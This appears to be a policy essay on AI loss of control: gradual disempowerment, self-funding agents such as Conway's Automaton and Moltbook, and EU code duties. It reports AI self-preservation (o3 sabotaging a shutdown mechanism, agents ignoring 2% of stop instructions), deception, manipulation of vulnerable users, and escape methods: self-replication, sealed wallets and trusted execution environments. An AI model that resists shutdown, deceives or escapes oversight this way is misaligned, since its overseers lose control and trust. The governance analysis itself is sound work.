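*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small advances in AI, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems depend on human work and thought, and so tend to fail if they neglect human needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

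In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. A café serves people because they have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to. Companies would then sell more to whoever still had money, including businesses run by AI. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to faster rivals.

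States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its streets with AI would have less reason to do either. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing law to them.

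Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a destructive idea could outlast the people it harmed. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models behave the same way. This is only weak evidence, because people did the posting and the harm was small.

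Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can make things worse as well as better, so a healthy state won't necessarily correct an unhealthy economy, or the reverse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to shape both law and public attitudes. Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The temptation to replace people with AI would affect companies, governments and audiences at the same time, so there might be no healthy institution left to correct the others.

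The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have little say in where society goes. It could also be *absolute disempowerment*, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the systems' combined effect could still drift away from what people wanted.

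### Ownership, votes and the power to reverse course

Unemployed people who own shares in the machines might be able to live on dividends, but they could still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that ownership does not preserve power when new wealth grows quickly. The example is weaker evidence that owners would become poor, because many of those landowners stayed comfortable for generations. People who own nothing would have no dividends to live on.

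*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that, with growth, supporting people would take only a small share of the economy, but notes that an AI could still want the land and energy they use. It argues that the law would protect people only if the AI's losses from doing without them and from a conflict add up to more than the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 5% of the economy, and an AI would lose 3% without their work and 4% in a conflict. The total of 7% is enough to protect them. If their work becomes worthless to the AI, the total falls to 4%, which is too little. This reasoning assumes that the AI bargains for itself. If AI systems obeyed their owners, people would need protection from the owners instead.

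*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, argues that people could use politics to address disempowerment. They could still vote for representatives and regulate AI, and the state could redistribute what the A-corps earned. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respond to their votes. They compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue.

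*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent a great deal of oil money on citizens who have little say in how they are ruled. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. This fits the paper's main recommendation, that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

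People can also change their minds. Klarna, for example, promised to hire people again after its AI assistant served customers badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a company or country that turns back alone will lose out to its competitors. That makes a reversal difficult but not impossible. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though replacing those was far cheaper than giving up AI would be.

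The hardest objection to answer is about evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all work, employers and governments would still need people for the other half. Labour's share of income was also stable when the paper appeared, which suggests that disempowerment had not gone far by then.

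Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They concede that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people. In their simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, which makes it hard to test until late in the process. Estimates of the risk are guesses for the same reason. They quote Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result.

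### The Institute for Security and Technology's indicators

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". She and her colleagues are more cautious in their report. They call loss of control hypothetical, say that hard evidence of AI's potential for it does not yet exist, and take no position on the current level of risk.

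Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example or sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | A model behaves well in tests and differently once in use |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people | In an experiment, models learned to target the 2% of users open to manipulation and treated the rest properly |
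| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | GPT-4 told a worker it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or resources beyond set limits | A system makes unexpected network connections or asks for unusual permissions |
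| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | A chatbot trained for high ratings agrees with users who are dangerously mistaken |
| Model and behaviour drift | Slowly becoming less aligned through use and feedback | User ratings reward persuasive answers over true ones |

All seven concern what a model does, so they can reveal a gradual loss of control over one system when the model's behaviour is the cause, but not when its operators have become careless. For example, none of them would change if an official stopped reading the advice an AI wrote for her and signed whatever it recommended. They would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

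The evidence in the interview has the same gap. Tkeshelashvili cites models that deceive evaluators and change code to avoid shutdown, which shows misbehaviour but not that people oversee AI less than they used to. The interviews in *Signals in the Noise* address the erosion of oversight more directly, but there were only 14, and they record expert judgement rather than measurements.

### An agency that delegates more each year

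Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year and employs 400 caseworkers. In the first year an AI system drafts the decisions and a caseworker checks each one. By the third year the system decides the 60,000 simplest claims alone, and staff check one in twenty. By the fifth year it decides every claim, and the remaining 150 caseworkers hear appeals using summaries the system writes. By the seventh year a second AI system hears most appeals, and 20 caseworkers are left.

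In the ninth year a new minister wants the agency to give more weight to mental illness. The systems accept the instruction, but nobody can tell whether they are following it, because nobody is sure what a correct decision would now look like. Returning to human decisions would take two years, and many claimants would go unpaid in that time. As far as anyone knows, each system has followed its instructions throughout, and staff could switch it off in a minute.

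| Text | When its definition would apply | Who would owe a duty under it |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Year nine at the earliest, and only if an off switch that nobody dares to use does not count as control | Nobody |
| Singapore Consensus | Year nine, if nobody can see a way back | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Probably never, though year nine is arguable | The model's developer, if it signed the code |
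| California, New York and Illinois | Probably never, since no model evades control and no injury follows from a loss of control | The model's developer |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Year one, the first time the system breaks a rule | The model's developer, if the bill became law |

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could apply to the agency in its ninth year, even though the Report sets aside passive loss of control and only partly covers it under human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus counts ceded control, but it might not cover the agency if the agency knows how to hire and train new caseworkers and so has a clear, if slow, path to regaining control.

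Under the EU code, the minister could argue that she cannot reliably direct a model if she cannot tell whether it obeys her. But the developer might test the same model and find that it follows instructions well. The agency lacks people who know how to judge a claim, and the code's definition does not cover that shortage because it concerns control of a model.

None of these texts places a duty on the agency, although it made every choice that led to year nine. The developer may not know that the caseworkers have gone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss has to happen downstream, where people bring AI into society. The EU AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses fit the case better because they cover decisions about public benefits. Once they take effect, the agency will have to assign oversight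 to competent people from the start, whether or not anyone has lost control.

### Where to draw the line

The agency lost control gradually, not in any single year. Each step was a small change from the year before and may have saved money or shortened the wait for claimants. Going back became harder whenever a caseworker left, but no single departure was decisive. The departures also removed the people who could have judged how much control remained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same pattern in society as a whole, where reasonable individual decisions can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

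A dramatic event would make it easier to date the loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss as a build-up of weaknesses until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, though people would learn the date too late to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss that doesn't require such an event, and they list where any tipping points lie as an open question.

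The Institute for Security and Technology uses reversibility as a test, with the move from Level 3 to Level 4 on its warning scale depending on whether people can still change course. The agency could still go back, but doing so might take three months in year five and two years in year nine, and someone would have to decide how long is too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that acceptable levels of risk are especially hard to set when the effects are spread across society.

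The law may need a threshold anyway, because an agency cannot comply with a duty that has no defined start. Legislators already set thresholds for things that change gradually. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the limit is still useful because police can test for it and drivers can plan for it. A threshold for gradual loss of control would likewise have to be easy to check and early enough that people could still act, but it would not have to mark the moment control is lost.

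A law might require the agency to show every year, in a practical test, that it could return to having humans make decisions within 90 days. The agency would probably fail by year seven, but it might pass in year five, when it still had 150 caseworkers who could train others. If it narrowly passed, it would have a good reason to keep those caseworkers.

Such a rule would have limits. A hundred agencies could each pass the test by counting on the same few retired caseworkers, but all the agencies would fail if they had to go back at once. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that countries without the rule may pull ahead. The argument in *Position* for early taxes also applies here, so Parliament would have to set the 90-day limit while the agency still employed people who could judge whether it was realistic.

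## When people release an autonomous AI on purpose

People can also give up control of an AI quickly. Suppose a programmer gives an agent some money, instructs it to earn enough to keep itself running, and deletes the only password that can shut it down. Everything then happens as she intended. It is unclear whether she has lost control, surrendered it or misused the AI, and the answer affects who should have prevented the release.

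Bengio and colleagues name three possible motives for designing or instructing an AI system to undermine human control: malice, the belief that people should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment, which may lead some people to remove an AI's restrictions for ethical reasons. They consider it very uncertain how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems in this way. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it. With 700 million users, that would be about a million people. Hardly any of them are likely to want to release an AI from human control, but a single person with the right skills might be able to do it.

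Money is a more ordinary motive. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on agents that outlive their owners, argues that people put agents beyond their own control mainly for profit. An agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is harder for a platform to suspend, so it might earn more. *The Agent Economy* (2026) is more idealistic and proposes agents that are "genuine economic peers to humans" with identities independent of any human operator.

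The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous AI as one way loss of control could happen. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The known facts about the two projects support a weaker claim.

### Conway and Moltbook

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software for an agent that has to pay for its own computing. When someone first runs it, the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts working on an instruction from its creator. It can edit most of its own code and start copies of itself, each with its own wallet. It switches to a cheaper AI model as its balance falls, and stops when the balance reaches zero. The cryptocurrency site Bankless quotes its developer, who uses the name Sigil, announcing it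 as the first AI to earn its existence and replicate without a human.

This claim describes a design, and Conway Research gives no figures for what any agent has earned. Its software also leaves people several means of control. The agents run on the project's own servers and can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Conway or any of those companies could cut off part of what they need. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes more generally that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone, but operators can still shut down the servers or models it relies on. Cutting off access would be less effective against an agent using Kimi K2.5, which Conway also lists, because the model's weights are public and the agent could run it elsewhere.

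Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised an objection that applies even if people can stop the agents. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he told Sigil that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world because it already produced worthless content instead of solving people's problems. For example, an agent could spend a month on work nobody wants if no one checks it during that time.

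Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which attracted worldwide attention in early 2026 when agents appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. But people register the agents and tell them what to post about, as a commentary for WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, pointed out. A security researcher also found that people with the right access key could post their own words as an agent's, according to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*

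In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from people's. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. When a person steps in, the timing becomes irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0. Gaps of one, one and ten hours also average four hours, but their score is above 1.

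Li studied 55,932 agents over two weeks and classed 15.3% of the active ones as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (scores above 1). None of six viral episodes came from a clearly autonomous agent, according to a passage of the study quoted in Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It*, though two of the accounts had posted too little to classify. Regular timing suggests that nobody prompted each post, but it is weak evidence of autonomy because the owner may still have told the agent what to write about.

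### How far a release can go

A more serious attempt to give up control uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent can create its wallet keys there, so the person who launched it can't take the money back. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) claims that agents in one such project, Spore.fun, already operate with "no human able to reach in and stop them". This is probably an overstatement, because the machine's owner can still switch it off. The agent then survives only if another copy can start elsewhere.

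Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, a person pays for the agent and can stop it easily. At Level 2, the agent's expected revenue is at least equal to its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Suppose an agent earns $40 a day and spends $25 on a model, $6 on servers, $2 on transaction fees and $5 on repeating failed tasks, leaving a profit of $2. If its failures double, it loses $3 a day and will eventually run out of money. Even a profitable Level 2 agent stops if its host shuts it down. A Level 3 agent keeps running by starting new copies faster than people remove them, and a Level 4 agent also changes its methods and code when platforms try to block it.

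Qu and colleagues argue that agents like this are a near-term possibility, but accept that none had reached Level 4 by April 2026. Evidence on how much agents can earn is also limited. One person reported that an agent had made about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. In a 2025 test, leading agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects, though agents have improved a great deal since then and could probably complete more now.

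A developer can also release an agent only partly. If all its copies draw on one wallet that he can empty, he can still hinder them. If each copy has its own wallet but pays him a share of its profits, he makes money from agents he may no longer be able to stop. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent agents.

### Lost, surrendered or misused

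There are at least three ways to classify a deliberate release. One is to define loss of control by its result, so that an AI nobody can stop is out of control however it got there. The 2026 Report's definition fits this view because it does not depend on whether anyone wanted the system to be outside control.

Someone else might reply that people can only lose control *against their will*. A man who opens a cage and lets his bird fly away has not lost the bird. On this view, the programmer gave up control, which may be foolish or wrong, but did not lose it.

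A release might be *misuse* rather than loss of control, because a person chose it and the AI did as it was told. The 2026 Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, which gives this view some support because the programmer's agent has not malfunctioned.

| Case | Loss is about the result | Loss must be unwilling | Release is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prankster's agent sends pizzas to strangers | A loss once stopping it would be extremely costly | The prankster surrendered control | Misuse, at least at first |
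| A state launches a cyber weapon that it can't recall | A loss, if nobody else can stop it either | The state surrendered control | Misuse to its victims, defence to the state |
| An owner frees an AI on moral grounds | A loss, even if the AI is harmless | The owner surrendered control | Doubtful, as the owner means no harm |
| A stranger makes an open-weight model autonomous | A loss when the stranger's copy escapes, not when the developer publishes | The stranger surrendered control of that copy | Misuse by the stranger, not by the developer |

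The prankster's case shows why release should not be treated only as misuse. He may expect his agent to run out of money by Sunday, but it could find that selling the strangers' addresses to fraudsters pays better and still be running two years later. He intended the pizzas but not the fraud. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may drift into illegal work because it pays more. Misuse also normally ends when the police arrest the user, but arresting the prankster would not stop his agent.

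A state might build a weapon without a recall signal because an enemy who discovered the signal could use it to disable the weapon. The state could still keep some control by setting an end date in advance. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, spread far beyond its target, but its makers had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. A weapon that chose its own targets and had no such date could reach hospitals in the country that launched it. The government would then want back the control it had willingly given up.

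When an owner releases an AI on purpose, she gives up her own control by choice, but others can lose theirs without agreeing to it. Before the release, a court could have ordered her to switch the AI off, and afterwards that order would be useless. This is true even when she acts on moral grounds, where the case for calling the release a surrender is strongest. She might answer that nobody should have had the power to switch off a being with moral claims of its own. Even if she is right, the court has lost control, though that may be a good thing.

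Releasing an autonomous AI built on open weights takes two decisions, which may be made a year apart by people who have never met. First, a developer publishes the weights. At that point, each copy may still have a user who can stop it. Then someone gives one copy a wallet and gives up the ability to stop it.

The result is probably the best test of whether control has been lost. When a forest fire is out of control, firefighters have the same job whether lightning or an arsonist started it, and the arsonist has still committed a crime. Similarly, releasing an AI on purpose can be both a loss of control and misuse. If loss had to be unwilling, an owner who carelessly forgot the password would have lost control, but one who destroyed it on purpose would not, although the second case is surely no less worrying.

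### Risk assessment, responsibility and safeguards

If companies treat deliberate release as misuse, their risk assessments may miss it. An agent that supports itself by selling blog posts would fit only one of the four risks in the EU code, loss of control, and the sources the code lists for that risk mostly concern the model's own behaviour. A company might therefore test whether its model resists shutdown on its own initiative, but not how long the model could keep running if a user wanted it to. To test that, the company could give the model a wallet and an instruction to stay online, then ask a second team to remove it.

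The word "evading" causes a similar problem in California, because an agent hardly evades a user who deliberately released it. It might still evade its developer, though this is harder to argue for an open-weight model.

The releaser appears responsible if a release is classed as misuse, and the developer if it is classed as a malfunction. According to Qu and colleagues, courts usually attribute harm to developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. Harm is harder to trace to a person when an agent has rewritten its own code and produced several generations of copies, and the releaser may be anonymous or dead. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds that responsibility may be spread over model providers, chip makers, computing networks and investors, none of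 whom can see inside the sealed agent.

Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal identity so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance. People might use this to shift blame onto the agent, so they would also keep those who enable or profit from a release liable. They want authorities to be able to freeze an agent's funds, although they also point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the network. However, Conway's agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze them.

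The choice of safeguards depends on who might release the AI. Conway Research gives every agent a "constitution" that the agent cannot change and that forbids harm even when the agent would otherwise run out of money. These rules might have stopped the prankster's agent from committing fraud. But the software is open source, so a malicious releaser could delete the rules before launch, and a state would write its own. Training the model to obey people doesn't solve the problem either, because an obedient model might follow an instruction to ignore all later instructions. Tests for misalignment could miss this because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

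Limits on access don't rely on the releaser's good intentions. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in agents' computer rentals, adding costs to fully automated transactions, and verifying that customers in sensitive settings are human. These checks would also burden people who run ordinary agents, and a state could probably evade them. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can refuse service to an agent that appears to have no owner. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after publication, so it would need to find out beforehand whether the model can support itself.

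## What a vague term does to the duties of AI developers

Developers that sign the EU code have to turn the term "loss of control" into tests, thresholds and decisions about whether to release a model. The companies whose models the code covers therefore decide much of what the term means in practice.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

A term is *ambiguous* if it has more than one meaning, and *vague* if its meaning is clear but its boundary is not. "Loss of control" is ambiguous because it can refer to one system misbehaving or to humanity losing its future, and a legislature can remove the ambiguity by choosing one of them. "Reliably" is vague because most people agree on what it means but may disagree about whether a model that obeys 98% of the time is reliable, which a numerical threshold would settle.

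*Open texture* is harder to remove, because it concerns cases that nobody has foreseen. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 by imagining an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew gigantic, and asking whether it would still be a cat. People use the word "cat" without difficulty because no such animal has appeared. A longer definition would cover only the oddities its author had thought of.

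The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to roller skates or a toy car. Someone has to decide, probably by considering what the rule is for. Hart thought that such cases could arise under any legal rule.

The phrase "shut down a model" also has open texture. Suppose an agent uses its own answers to train a smaller model, which continues the agent's work on someone else's computers. The developer then deletes every copy of the original weights. In one sense the developer has shut the model down, but in another the model still exists in a new form. Requiring shutdowns to succeed 99.9% of the time would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what counts as the model.

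### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can decide unclear cases in advance or leave them until they arise. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by whether the content of the law is determined before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because drivers know the limit before they set off, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

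Rules cost more to write, since somebody has to work out the right limit. Standards cost more to apply, since drivers and their lawyers have to guess what a court will decide. Kaplow's argument therefore favours rules for common and similar conduct, and standards for rare and varied conduct. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of applications *n* is large enough:

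n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a precise rule on stopping AI models would take €2 million of research to write, and a vaguer standard €200,000. For each model, a company would spend €10,000 working out what the rule requires, or €60,000 for the standard. The rule costs €1.8 million more to write but saves €50,000 per model, so it becomes cheaper overall after 36 models. If ten companies each released four advanced models a year, that would take about eleven months. But if new kinds of model made the rule useless after six months, it would have covered only 20 models, and the standard would have been cheaper.

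Whether a precise rule or a standard is better thus depends on how long the rule would last, which is hard to predict in AI. Standards can also become more predictable as decisions in early cases guide later ones. Companies have no such guidance on loss of control yet. Under the EU code, they have to interpret the standard themselves before they release a model, and officials review their interpretation afterwards.

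### The chain of duties in the EU code

The code by Samwald and colleagues requires a company to complete a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the EU market. The company must first identify the systemic risks, including loss of control.

The company then writes *risk scenarios*, which describe how each risk might materialise. The code calls for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail, and by choosing them the company starts to define loss of control. One company might write a single scenario in which a model copies itself to servers abroad. Another might add one in which thousands of agents keep working after their users tell them to stop. The company bases its risk analysis on these scenarios, so it may never test specifically for a danger that they leave out.

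The company next runs *model evaluations*, which test what the model can do and tends to do. These must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so they may reveal a danger that the scenarios missed. Independent outsiders must normally test the model as well. But according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, a company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that already meets the code's conditions. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different risk scenario. A company with a narrow idea of loss of control is less likely to foresee one, so its reading of the term can affect whether outsiders test the model.

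The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

The company sets *risk tiers* to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. They must also be defined by capabilities, though the company may add propensities. For example, one tier could be the model's ability to evade a simple monitoring program, and a higher one its ability to copy itself without help. A model that could follow instructions but often did not might reach neither tier.

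If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It might retrain the model, limit who can use it, or keep it off the market. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. These samples let officials see what the model did, regardless of what the company called it.

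Some definitions in the code's glossary limit the company's freedom more than others. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that providers themselves accept as best at the time, while "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If every developer used the same easy test for loss of control, that test might be best practice, but it would not be state of the art once researchers had published a much better one.

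Evaluations and risk estimates must be at least state of the art, while the risk tiers need only be appropriate. A company therefore has less freedom in choosing how to measure a risk than in deciding which results are too dangerous. The framework that contains the tiers must also be state of the art, but research cannot establish how much risk people should accept.

### The deadlines for reporting incidents

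Companies also have to report *serious incidents*. Under Measure 9.3 of the code, the deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of secure storage by the model itself or someone else |
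| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

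The list does not include loss of control. No deadline would apply if a model ignored every command for a week but harmed nothing, whereas the company would have five days if a model copied its own weights off a server, even if staff deleted the copy within a minute. The deadlines are easier to apply than the California, New York and Illinois clauses that use the undefined term, because staff can check whether weights have left a server without agreeing on what "control" means.

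It is also unclear whether the five-day deadline covers every cyberattack. Where the AI Act defines a term, its definition prevails over the code. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its effects: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights duties, and serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on that list, so a company could argue that an attack with none of these effects is not a serious incident and that the five-day deadline does not apply.

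This may matter for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack by 20 July 2026, so its first report would have been due by 25 July under the code's list. OpenAI filed a report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts the Act required one.

Incidents that are not on the list can still have consequences under the code. A *near miss* is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If near misses undermine a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, the company must update its report on the model. The week of ignored commands might well qualify, but the company would make that judgment first.

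### A model that ignores 2% of stop instructions

Suppose a company tests a coding agent in 500 runs, and in each one a user tells it to stop halfway through a task. The agent carries on in ten runs, or 2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.1% and 3.6%. A switch outside the model that cuts the agent's access to the computer works every time.

On a narrow reading, loss of control covers only failures that people could not easily end and that could do large-scale harm. On a broad reading, it covers any failure to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The company has to assess the risk either way, but the assessments would differ.

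| Duty | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios | The agent disables the switch or copies itself elsewhere | Many agents also ignore ordinary stop instructions |
| Evaluate the model | Test whether the agent resists the switch | Also measure how often it ignores users, and find out why |
| Decide what is acceptable | The 2% hardly matters while the switch works | The company must set a limit for ignored instructions, or explain why it needs none |
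| Reduce the risk | Protect the switch | Also retrain the agent, or connect the user's stop button to the switch |
| Report to the AI Office | Results on the switch, and perhaps not the 2% | The 2%, its margin of error and the reason for accepting it |
| Report incidents | Only if one of the listed harms occurs | The same |

On the broad reading, the company might set its limit at 3%. The measured rate of 2% would pass, but the upper end of the plausible range would not. The code requires a *safety margin* for uncertainty in the tests, so the company should probably run more tests or improve the agent before release.

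The company would also need to know whether a second attempt to stop the agent usually works. If each attempt failed independently 2% of the time, two in a row would fail only once in 2,500 cases. But the failures may have a common cause. Suppose only 20 of the 500 runs involved deleting files, and all ten failures were among them. The agent would have ignored half of the stop instructions it received while deleting files, when stopping matters most.

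A company using the narrow reading might never discover this, since it would have no reason to investigate the ten runs. The broad reading is therefore safer for deciding what to investigate, even if most of the failures turn out to be trivial. It also creates more work. If users gave the agent a million stop instructions a day, it would ignore about 20,000 of them, too many for the company to investigate individually.

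### How five developers have filled in the term

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what results would make them add safeguards. These frameworks differ widely in how they treat loss of control.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 focuses on whether a model can undermine control. It considers situational awareness and *stealth*, a model's ability to get around oversight. A model reaches the first level when DeepMind can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control if it had no extra safeguards. In 2025, DeepMind researchers published eleven tests for situational awareness and five for stealth. A perfectly obedient model could reach the first level, because the tests measure what a model can do.

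OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has no main category for loss of control. The closest is AI self-improvement, which reaches its highest level if, for example, a model helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework lists self-replication and undermining safeguards separately, as research topics without thresholds.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. One of the dangers it now covers is sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The test is whether such systems could plausibly act in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. The answer depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do, but the test does not produce a number.

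xAI did set a number in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It committed to a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The threshold is easy to check, but honesty is only loosely related to control, since a model may truthfully announce that it is going to ignore an instruction.

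Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. A framework with that scope would no longer be enough in the United States, because California now requires large developers' frameworks to cover models that evade control.

| Developer and framework | What it measures for loss of control | Numerical threshold | Signed the EU code |
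|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Situational awareness and stealth | None | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mainly AI self-improvement | Progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Opportunity and ability to carry out sabotage | None for sabotage | Yes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty under pressure | Below 50% | Only the chapter on safety and security |
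| Meta, February 2025 | Nothing | None | No, it refused in July 2025 |

Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have also signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

None of these five frameworks has a threshold for an agent that ignores 2% of stop instructions. DeepMind's levels depend on whether the agent could hide what it was doing, OpenAI's on how much it speeds up research, and xAI's on whether it lies. The companies could still catch the problem, since they run many tests that their frameworks do not tie to a threshold. But an outsider would struggle to show that any of them had broken its own rules by releasing the agent.

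### Arguments for and against more precision

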